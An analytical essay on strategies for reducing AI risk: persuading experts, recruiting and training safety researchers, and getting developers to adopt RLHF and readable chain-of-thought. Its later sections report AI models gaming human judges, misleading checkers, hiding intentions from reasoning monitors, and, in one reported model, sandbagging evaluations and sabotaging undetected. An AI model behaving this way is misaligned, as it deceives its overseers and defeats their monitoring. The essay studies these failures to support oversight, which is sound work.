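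Eleven people on each side is a small sample, and superforecasters may be unusually slow to change their minds, since their reputations depend on not overreacting. Scientists in other fields who tried the same format report more changes of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% gave some version of "it's complicated". In those projects the two sides usually ran an experiment together, which forecasters arguing about 2100 could not do.

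Many of the sceptics regarded their own estimates of the risk as worryingly high. One thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A persuader who wants that person's support for a safety measure can skip the argument about probabilities and talk about the measure.

### From agreement to action

Agreeing with a statement about AI risk commits an expert to little, as Field's survey shows. In the survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. We can't tell from either answer what a respondent will work on next.

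Gates's interviews are the best evidence on whether conversation changes what experts do, because Gates followed up with the interviewees five to six months later. In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented some arguments for concern and asked the researchers what they thought of them. Of the 86 researchers contacted afterwards, 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

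15% of 82 is about 12 people. The 97 interviews took between 65 and 97 hours, so each reported new action took roughly five to eight hours of conversation, not counting the time spent finding interviewees and preparing. In the notation of the chain, a would be about 0.3 if the people who acted were among those whose beliefs had changed. GuySrinivasan's 3% for a and k together is not comparable, since a new action at work may be much smaller than building a safe AI.

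More than three times as many interviewees reported a changed belief as reported a changed action. These figures had no control group either, and the interviewees were reporting to the person who had interviewed them. Some would have come across the same ideas in those months anyway. But both figures came from the same people under the same pressure to please, so the gap between them probably reflects a real difference.

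Gates later looked for ways to predict who would be affected and found few. Interviewees who expected human-level AI soon, or who were sympathetic to the arguments, were no more likely to report a lasting effect. People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds about something were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people), and nobody who said they hadn't changed their mind went on to do anything new. None of the people who did act had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. Gates did not correct for the number of correlations tested, so some of these patterns may be chance. A researcher with limited time could ask "did any of this change your mind?" at the end of a talk, since the answers are a better guide to whom to write to again than polite expressions of interest.

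Marius Hobbhahn reached a similar view through informal conversations. As a doctoral student in Tübingen, he discussed AI safety with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them doctoral students, in chats, talks and poster sessions. Most were more open than he had expected, although the handful of professors tended to dismiss the subject faster. People took him more seriously when he opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a neural network, than when he opened with extinction. He began by trying to convince people to work on safety, but came to advise "explain don't convince". Even people who agreed that the problem was very large and knew they could contribute rarely did anything different.

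Hobbhahn's explanation is mostly about careers. A doctoral student needs publications in a recognised field, and safety was not yet one. His listeners most wanted a project close to the work they were already doing. He would suggest interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to people who worked on neural networks, and the design of reward signals to people who trained systems by trial and error. Gates's interviewees asked for much the same thing. The risk is that researchers relabel their existing work as safety and change nothing. Hobbhahn saw this often enough to warn about it, and admits to having done it himself.

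Hobbhahn's account is one person's impression of his own success. But he and Gates separately ran into the same obstacle, and better arguments won't remove it. If researchers who accept the argument don't act because they can't see a publishable first step, someone has to come up with first steps. That takes technical knowledge, so a safety researcher is better placed to do it than a professional campaigner.

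### The competition from AI persuaders

AI systems have become very good at the conversational part of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, 4,055 people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000, or £10 if they were randomly chosen members of the public.

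| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and practised on real people. They then spent another eight hours being coached with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved on their earlier performance by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people tested beat the AI's average.

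The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. For humans and AI alike, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Persuaders who relied on stories or shared values did no better than those who relied on facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that AI conversations weaken belief in conspiracy theories even when people think the AI is a human.

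In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Almost all of this wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, and the AI's from 12.9 to 1.9. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give four and a half months later. By this measure, a single conversation with a stranger,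 human or AI, has very little lasting effect. Any study of AI-risk messages that ends on the day itself, including Wilson's, Field's and Kestin and Soares's, may be recording an effect that will be gone by the following year. Half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect after five or six months, but they had a longer conversation, about their own profession, and were describing their own memories, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues compared ratings with those of a control group.

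This leaves safety researchers with little reason to argue with strangers in writing. An AI system can hold such conversations faster, with more facts and with any number of people at once, and the debaters' experience suggests that training would not close the gap. The same systems will argue the opposite case for anyone who asks, so better advocacy won't necessarily favour the side that is right.

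The experiments leave open how persuasion works between colleagues, because the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. A machine-learning researcher can also check a claim about machine learning, which most people cannot do with a stream of figures about public policy. The researcher's remaining advantages are access to people who already trust them, knowledge of which project a particular colleague could start on, and the ability to produce evidence. The sceptics in the forecasting project expected to be moved by a demonstration in a real system, and making one is direct technical work.

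## Recruiting and training people for safety work

Marius Hobbhahn's listeners in Tübingen mostly agreed with him and went back to their own projects, but he changed careers. In his first week at university in 2015, somebody gave him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 a charitable grant let him do safety research on the side. In early 2023 he paused the doctorate to join MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. There he concluded that AI systems that deceive their makers were the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for them, so he founded Apollo Research to develop such tests.

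Hobbhahn told this story to Asya Bergal, a grantmaker who published it with several other stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Most of them have the same stages. A person first comes across the idea through a book or a friend, then joins a group or course where other people take it seriously. Next they do a mentored project, which teaches them the work and gives them something to show an employer, and then they get a job. This took Hobbhahn eight years, but Bergal says many people, including some university students, are doing useful work within a year of first getting involved.

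In the chain of probabilities, the book changes a belief and the later stages help people act on it. These stages deal with the obstacles that stopped Hobbhahn's listeners, who couldn't identify a first project and worried about their careers. Hobbhahn had also worried about money and stability, and says the grant left him with "no excuse anymore".

### What people say influenced them

Bergal admits that she cherry-picked these stories, mostly from people whose work she admires. Her employer, Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has broader evidence. In 2023, its team that funds recruitment and training surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

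| Influence | Share naming it in their top four | People (of 329) |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The philosopher MacAskill is one of its founders. Bergal thinks far more people came to AI safety through the movement before 2023 than do now. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and she warns against treating it as a guide to what works today. MATS was very new then, which probably explains its low count.

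The team also found respondents ad hoc, partly through the recruiting organisations themselves, and people answering a funder's survey may think first of what it funds. The 60% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team funds so much of the field (MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, conferences, many university groups) that a newcomer could hardly avoid all of it. The survey also left out people whom a group bored or put off, since they aren't working on these risks, so it can't distinguish a group that recruited one student and repelled ten from one that recruited one and repelled nobody.

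Still, respondents could answer "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", and some did. Most named a deliberate effort by somebody else, which is fair evidence that such efforts reach the people who end up in the field. It doesn't show how many of those people would have entered the field anyway.

### Why a mediocre workshop can work

Bergal claims that programmes and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, but that written and video content is "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few very successful pieces have most of the effect and most pieces reach hardly anyone.

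Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. A call with 80,000 Hours during his degree had persuaded him that he was being too perfectionist and could look into safety work without first being certain about it. So he spent a year on three safety internships. By his account, one was "kind of useless" for impact, one produced research of no great importance, and one was "a bit of a mess". But he saw that year that the field had real people and real jobs in it, and afterwards he took an offer from Anthropic.

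Bergal guesses that meeting people in person makes a career change feel possible to someone who had only followed the subject online. If so, most of the benefit comes from the other people in the room, and the organisers don't need to be brilliant. Adam Kaufman, who works at the research nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks he probably owes his job to one conversation with its chief executive at a student retreat. Essays, by contrast, compete with everything else their readers could be reading, and only a few succeed. In the survey, Yudkowsky's writing was mentioned more than twice as often as the next author's, and most people who have blogged about AI risk presumably weren't mentioned at all.

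A student retreat is a safer use of a safety researcher's free weekend than an essay, unless there is already some sign that people want to read the researcher's essays. A retreat can still fail. 80,000 Hours warns that university groups easily fall apart without strong organisers, and a survey of people who stayed in the field won't include the groups that collapsed.

### The growth of the field, and BlueDot's part in it

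The field grew roughly thirtyfold in eight years, or about 50% a year, to more than a thousand people by 2025. 80,000 Hours, which compiled these estimates from other people's counts, credits some of the growth to the arrival of capable chatbots and much of it to deliberate recruitment. If the rate held, there would be at least 1,500 people by 2026. That is an extrapolation, and a good newer count would be useful because the number of trainees has risen sharply. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) puts the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, more than the whole field had a year earlier.

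BlueDot is the usual example of what recruitment can achieve, with nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time safety jobs and a staff of seven. These figures are already old. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists more than 10,000 people trained, a team of 20 and $71 million raised. The alumni count is surprisingly high for a field of a thousand-odd people. BlueDot's graduates may now be most of the field, the field may have grown a great deal since 2025, or the two counts may define safety jobs differently. Different definitions seem likely to be at least part of the explanation.

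How many of the thousand are there because of the course depends on the size of its effect. 80,000 Hours assumes 10 percentage points, which gives the 100 careers worked out earlier, or about 14 per member of staff. If the effect is only 2 points, the course accounts for 20 careers, or about three per member of staff.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* attempts to measure the real effect of that year's course on the 342 people who received places. When they applied, 18 were working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 were, according to their online profiles and an alumni survey. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on safety, so BlueDot claims only that the course got them there sooner and better prepared. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

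Twenty out of 123 is 16%, higher than the 10 percentage points that 80,000 Hours assumed. At roughly £440 per student, the whole course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20 careers, which is very cheap if the estimate is right. But students applied in January 2022 and the follow-up was in January 2024, and ChatGPT came out in between. Many people who had no plans to work on AI safety in early 2022 changed their minds for reasons unrelated to any course. BlueDot judged the 20 cases itself, from the alumni's own accounts, and had no comparison group, although it could have used the roughly one hundred applicants it had turned down.

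How much the other 85 matter depends on timelines. If the course brought each of them into the field six months early, it added about 42 years of work. That equals less than one and a half careers if everyone has a thirty-year career ahead, but more than eight if only five useful years remain before very capable AI arrives.

### What the fellowships report

After a course, many people apply to a fellowship, usually a few months of supervised research. One fellowship, MATS, has trained 446 people over four years, and they have co-authored more than 150 papers. Żurek reports MATS figures showing that about 80% of the alumni who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded an organisation in the field. He doubts that fellowships in general do much better than 80% and gives reasons to expect worse, especially from short or remote ones. Kairos, which had a staff of three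 until early 2026, runs a remote mentoring programme and supports university groups. It counts around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core safety organisations after its programmes.

These percentages can change a lot depending on what happened to the former fellows who didn't reply. In its October 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 alumni, 46% of those it asked. Of the 72, 49% were working or interning on alignment and 29% were doing independent research on it, 78% in total. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the true share would be 36%, and if they had all stayed, it would be 90%. The true share is presumably in the upper half of that range, but alumni with good news are more likely to answer.

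Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, audited 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Some of the most impressive figures appear only in recruitment posts, including the claim by LASR Labs, a London programme, that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months but doesn't define the term.

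Thomas-Walters was most struck by the figure in MATS's reports that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without help, so their later careers may reflect whom the programme selected rather than any effect it had on them. She proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with applicants who only just missed, and checking who works on AI safety eighteen months later. This would take little work, because the programmes already have the application scores and most people's jobs can be looked up. The cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the few outstanding fellows who may account for most of a programme's value, though they may have needed the programme least.

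Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that its main goal is to get strong people into safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they arrive. In a survey of alumni, 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also pointed to Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn says would not exist without the fellowship. This is a good reply to anyone who counts only placements, but the comparison is still worth making, because it would require no change to how MATS chooses its fellows and could measure time saved as easily as jobs gained.

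### Who would have had the job otherwise

Suppose a course recruits someone who would never otherwise have entered the field, and that person gets a job at a safety organisation. The field gains a whole career only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty. If another applicant would have taken it, the gain is the difference between the two people's work. Thomas-Walters found almost no published evidence on this, since collecting it means asking employers rather than participants.

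As an illustration, say the runner-up for each job would have done 80% as well, and then leaves the field. BlueDot's contribution shrinks accordingly.

| Assumed effect of the course on each of 1,000 alumni | Careers added if jobs would have stayed empty | Careers added if a runner-up would have done 80% as well |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points (BlueDot's estimate for 2022) | 160 | 32 |
| 10 points (80,000 Hours) | 100 | 20 |
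| 2 points | 20 | 4 |

BlueDot began in 2021, so its seven staff have put in at most about 35 years of work. Four ten-year careers would produce 40 years, barely more than that, and this comparison leaves out the time of the course's outside facilitators. In the table's top left cell, the same staff have produced 1,600 years of work. People who find BlueDot obviously worthwhile and people who find it doubtful may disagree only about which cell is right.

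The runner-up for a safety job usually stays in the field. They may take another safety job and displace someone else, and so on until someone leaves the field. So the gain from recruiting is closer to the difference between the recruit and the weakest person who would otherwise have had any safety job, which could be large. A recruit who founds an organisation, as Hobbhahn did, adds jobs without displacing anyone.

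How replaceable a recruit is depends on the kind of work. According to 80,000 Hours, some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants but only a small fraction are good enough, so the best candidate is often significantly better than the second best, and some organisations struggle to hire anybody. But there are many junior researchers. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek, and about 2,200 people applied for some 120 places at MATS in summer 2026 (MATS 2026). With that many candidates near the cutoff, one more adds little.

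Late in 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a lack of senior people able to supervise juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people well, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate. A fellowship provides such a recommendation. A 2025 survey of MATS alumni was voluntary, so it leans towards successful fellows. The benefits respondents named most often were better research skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The last three mainly help fellows get hired.

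Organisers and managers are scarce as well. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, compared with about 300 in all other kinds of safety work. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship but only a few from qualified people for the job of helping to run it. 80,000 Hours thinks donations could rise sharply if Anthropic goes public. That would pay for more jobs but would not produce mentors any faster.

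A safety researcher who wants to help the field grow might do better to supervise someone who is already persuaded than to persuade one more student. Supervision uses the researcher's technical knowledge, provides the reference that employers look for, and usually produces some research. Most of the people who organise talks and courses can't supervise research.

Automation could make this imbalance worse. The people MATS interviewed expected AI systems to do much of the junior technical work within two to five years, reducing demand for people to do it and increasing demand for judgement about what to work on. One reader of Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, and favoured putting less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment already. Others replied that much of the useful work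 is in policy and communication, where this applies less. Bergal argued that people become useful quickly enough for most recruitment to be worthwhile even if AI timelines are very short, though high-school students are a partial exception.

### Researchers who already build AI

A capabilities researcher with ten years' experience who moves to safety could supervise others almost at once, and few other candidates could do the same job. But such researchers are much harder to recruit. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies can pay people millions of dollars to speed up progress, which safety organisations cannot match. Established experts also seem harder to convince than students, as Hobbhahn found when he talked to professors.

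Vael Gates's interviews took roughly five to eight hours of conversation for each person who did something new at work. Nobody knows how many of those people later changed careers. If one in ten did, each career change took about 54 to 81 hours of conversation, or up to two working weeks, plus the time spent preparing and finding people to talk to. Spending two weeks to recruit a senior colleague would be an excellent use of time, and even twenty weeks might be acceptable. But the one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real number could be zero.

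Engineers at the frontier developers can switch to safety work without giving up their salary or employer, and they usually keep most of their friends. At these companies, putting a safety technique into a product is a separate job from inventing it, and it takes years of engineering experience and knowledge of the company's systems. MATS found that the companies fill these jobs largely from their own engineers, and that outside fellowships can't teach the work. Persuading a colleague may therefore be the main way to get someone committed to safety into one of these jobs, and a safety researcher at the same company is well placed to try.

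When someone switches from capabilities to safety, the loss to capabilities is small compared with the gain to safety. If 20,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, moving one person adds 0.1% to the safety effort and removes 0.005% of the capabilities effort, and the company will probably hire a replacement. In the notation used earlier, the switch brings S forward and hardly delays D. A recruit who trains in safety and then goes to work on capabilities delays S and hardly brings D forward, and the safety field also loses the benefit of their training.

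## Getting developers to adopt safer designs

A safety technique lowers the risk only if somebody who builds advanced AI uses it. *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, a short proposal from the Singularity Institute era, suggested that the institute publish a list of recommended research directions, on the grounds that AI researchers are probably much easier to persuade to change the course of their work than to quit. Writing the list would take a lot of effort. Somebody would have to know every major line of AI research well enough to judge it, have a good idea of what a friendly design might look like, and decide whether to name the dangerous lines or leave them out.

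### The 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013 Holden Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about MIRI's strategy, joined by Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who shared his doubts. Steinhardt, then a computer science graduate student at Stanford, later wrote the blog series that machine-learning researchers rated highest in Vael Gates's pilot survey. Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford, went on to co-found Anthropic, a frontier developer that he now runs. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements with a 62-page transcript, which is also on Open Philanthropy's website.

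Steinhardt was not convinced that safety has to be part of a system from the beginning. He described a sliding scale in which the more technical work people do on safety, the later in development a builder can add it. Builders willing to design for safety from the ground up need the least technical work, "but at the cost of much more outreach".

Researchers can offer a safety technique that works on a finished system to any company, including one that ignored safety until the month before release. A design that has to shape the whole system is useful only to a company that chose it years earlier, and since nobody knows which company will finish first, somebody has to persuade all the likely ones. If Steinhardt is right, technical work can replace some of this persuasion, because once a ground-up design becomes an add-on, companies no longer all need to be persuaded early.

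Yudkowsky doubted that the scale extends that far. He said he had never had much hope of going to a project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and showing it results that would make its AI safe. The project would need to have worked from the start with a level of concern "way, way beyond" anything he saw in AI projects at the time. He thought a friendly AI might reuse parts of a careless system, such as its vision software, but that nobody could add a friendly architecture on top of the whole system. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose architecture differs from that of a program written with as little design effort as possible. He expected the fastest route to advanced AI to be "some massive kluge" of machine learning, which is roughly what happened.

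Yudkowsky wanted to gather people who would do the research themselves rather than influence others. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a small team and needed a whole academic field. He wanted MIRI to convince researchers like Steinhardt's colleagues that the danger was real and that they should be careful and work on it. Karnofsky and Amodei believed it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind a safety issue and do something useful, while Yudkowsky believed it was hard.

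They also disagreed about how much technical work the outreach would take. Steinhardt and Amodei thought academics would formalise a problem themselves once somebody had explained it in plain English. Yudkowsky highly valued people who could do that but expected to meet few of them, and thought MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before anyone outside would finish it. A decade later, Hobbhahn found that listeners agreed with him but then wanted a project close to the one they already had, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

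Steinhardt also raised a commercial reason for hope. People would want AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down by hand, so they would have an incentive to find another way to specify them, and to get it right, before AI became superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on this. Steinhardt knew of nobody, and Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in thirty years.

### A rule for adoption

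The argument is easier to follow with a simple rule, offered only as an illustration. Say that a developer adopts a safer design when

w × r ≥ c,

where r is the amount of risk the design removes, c is the safety cost, and w is the weight the developer gives to risk, meaning the cost it will bear to remove one unit. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real company.

Suppose ten developers give reducing risk weights of 1 through 10, and a design removes one unit of risk. If the design costs 6, the five developers with weights of 6 or more adopt it. A persuader who raises every developer's weight by 1 gains one adopter, while an engineer who instead cuts the cost to 3 gains three.

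| Safety cost | Developers who adopt | Developers who adopt after persuasion adds 1 to every weight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

At a cost of 12, no developer adopts the safer design, and adding 1 to every developer's weight changes nothing, because the most concerned developer still has a weight of 11. The effort is not necessarily wasted, since it would win an extra adopter if somebody later halved the cost, but until then the developers are more worried and build the same things.

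In the table, persuasion changes the decisions of developers who are just short of the threshold, so, as in the 2011 discussion, it does least at the two extremes. The table doesn't show that technical work is the better use of time, since cutting a cost by 3 may take far more effort than raising ten weights by 1.

Yudkowsky's unconcerned project gives safety a weight w of about zero, so it will not accept any safety cost c. But the rule leaves out the possibility that a safer design may also be a better product. If v is the design's commercial value, the condition becomes w × r + v ≥ c, and once v is at least as large as c, even a developer with no interest in safety adopts the design. Steinhardt was in effect betting that safer designs would have commercial value.

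Rivals also affect the cost, because part of c is the business a developer loses to companies that skip the design. Suppose two developers each have a weight of 8, and a design costs 12 to adopt alone but 6 if the other developer adopts it too. Neither will go first, but both would accept an agreement to adopt it together. Separately persuading either developer that AI is dangerous won't lead it to adopt the design unless its weight rises by half, to 12.

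### Learning from human feedback

In 2013, Amodei suggested a way to connect an AI to human values without writing the values down. The AI would explain its output, and people would keep telling it whether the steps made sense. Yudkowsky objected to plans that rely on humans in the loop because he thought the machine would manipulate the humans. He said a system that predicts people well will have a category for what people agree with, and that category includes all the ways of fooling them.

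Four years later Amodei was one of six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who published a version of the idea. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues, 2017), they had people watch pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and choose the better one. A program called the reward model learned to predict those choices, and the robot trained by trial and error to earn high predicted scores. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. Paul Christiano, the lead author, was working on mathematical logic in connection with MIRI at the time of the 2013 conversation.

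OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the person judging the video as if it were grasping the object. This was a harmless instance of what Yudkowsky had predicted.

The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became standard because it made language models more useful. Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Applying the method to the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. It also made the models worse at some standard tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment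 tax, but they greatly reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training. Late in 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and other developers soon used the method too.

In the rule's terms, v was far above c, so a developer's concern about risk hardly mattered. The method also supports Steinhardt's scale, since developers apply it near the end, to a model that has already learned to predict text. Yudkowsky had doubted that projects without much concern about risk could use safety results at all, but he was wrong about this one. He might reasonably reply that he meant a different kind of result. In 2013 he expected only 10% of the work to go into specifying how an AI should learn what to value, and 90% into building the rest so that the specification kept working while the AI improved itself.

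#### The dispute over whether it helped

Critics of RLHF within the safety community argue that safety researchers turned an awkward text predictor into a successful product, and so brought more money and competitors into the AI race. Muehlhauser raised the general worry in 2013, saying that people can use knowledge about friendly AI to build advanced AI of any kind, and that somebody will. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at first, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway by the time it mattered more. He also thought this simple method was a necessary step towards better ones.

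Christiano's defence reduces the credit safety researchers deserve for RLHF as well as the blame. If companies would soon have developed it without their help, the researchers' work had little effect on either the AI race or safety, apart from the time saved and whatever the researchers learned by doing it first.

The evidence that RLHF improves safety is mixed. Companies use it to make models follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests, which a raw text predictor does not reliably do. But it rewards answers that people approve of, and people make mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues, including Steinhardt, gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to difficult questions. RLHF did not make the answers correct more often, but the checkers accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for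 questions on long texts and 18 for programming problems. RLHF therefore seems to work as long as people can judge the results, but it may make judging them harder.

Companies adopted RLHF because customers liked the results, and persuasion contributed almost nothing. Persuasion may have mattered earlier, if somebody's arguments led Christiano, Amodei and others to work on safety and led two AI companies to employ them to do it. That would be a success for recruitment, but it also depended on the recruits finding a technique that companies wanted for other reasons.

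### Readable reasoning

Amodei's suggestion in 2013 relied on people being able to read what the AI was doing. Yudkowsky granted that if friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier, and Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate. Yudkowsky did not expect transparency to be that easy. He said AI researchers first look for algorithms that work and try to understand them only afterwards, and that if an algorithm's internals are hard to make transparent, people give up "and use it anyway, of course".

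Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, gave safety researchers some transparency that nobody had planned. Before answering, these models write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, mostly in ordinary language. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer design, in which text passes through the layers once for each word the model writes. The model can carry a result from the late layers back to the early ones only by writing it down. On a task with enough steps, it therefore has to use the text as working memory, and people can usually read that text.

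*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) asked developers not to accidentally lose the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. It pointed out that models that misbehave often write down what they are doing, with phrases such as "Let's hack". An automated monitor can flag this text before the model acts. Twenty-two of the paper's 41 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although they signed as individuals. The 41 included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as well as Hobbhahn and Neel Nanda.

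The paper warned that four developments could make models' written reasoning less readable. Much longer training by trial and error, with rewards only for right answers, could let the language drift away from English. Grading the reasoning directly could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Training a model to give final answers that please people could also affect its reasoning, because the same network writes both. New architectures might let a model reason at length without writing anything.

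The appeal made modest requests of developers. It recommended that they devise tests of how well a monitor can read their models, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and take the results into account when deciding what to train and release. A developer considering an architecture that would make its models unreadable "might consider whether to proceed" and should record its decision. The appeal accepted that a developer could reasonably give up some readability for a large gain in safety, and warned that a firm commitment to keep the models' reasoning as it was might rule out better methods.

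#### What OpenAI did

At first, developers could follow most of this with little effort, because the reasoning was already readable and they mainly had to leave it alone. OpenAI's stated policy, as quoted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. In practice, this means that the automated graders that score a model's work in training should not see its reasoning. The policy is based on OpenAI's own research. In early 2025 Bowen Baker, later one of the appeal's senior authors, and his colleagues found that heavily penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning could teach it to leave the intentions out and misbehave anyway.

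In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, contrary to the policy, graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some training runs, and that this had affected released models. It fixed the error and found no clear evidence of damage. Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. So a developer that had accepted the argument, and employed several of its authors, still broke the rule without noticing, although it later looked for the error, reported it and let outsiders check.

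OpenAI also did what the appeal had asked for on testing. It built a set of tests, added results to the system cards of models going back to o3, and then released the data and code so that other developers could report their own results. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives an example of a safer option that uses more computing. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing it needs a monitorability tax.

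#### GPT-6 Astra

The reasoning became less readable anyway. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and sometimes it carried out sabotage undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. It also reported that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that it was adding monitoring to every external use of the model that involves tools, which takes significant computing power.

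Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, telling the model about a monitor can be enough to make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. In the card, OpenAI also promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", but does not define the limit.

Part of the controversy was about Astra's architecture. Two days before the release, The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, explains it as sending text several times through the same block of layers before the model writes anything. Each pass adds some reasoning that nobody can read. In published studies, such models match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing, so a developer who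 refuses the technique would need two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. OpenAI used it for only part of Astra, so its own saving is probably smaller. Unreadable reasoning also has a commercial advantage, because competitors find it harder to copy when training their own models.

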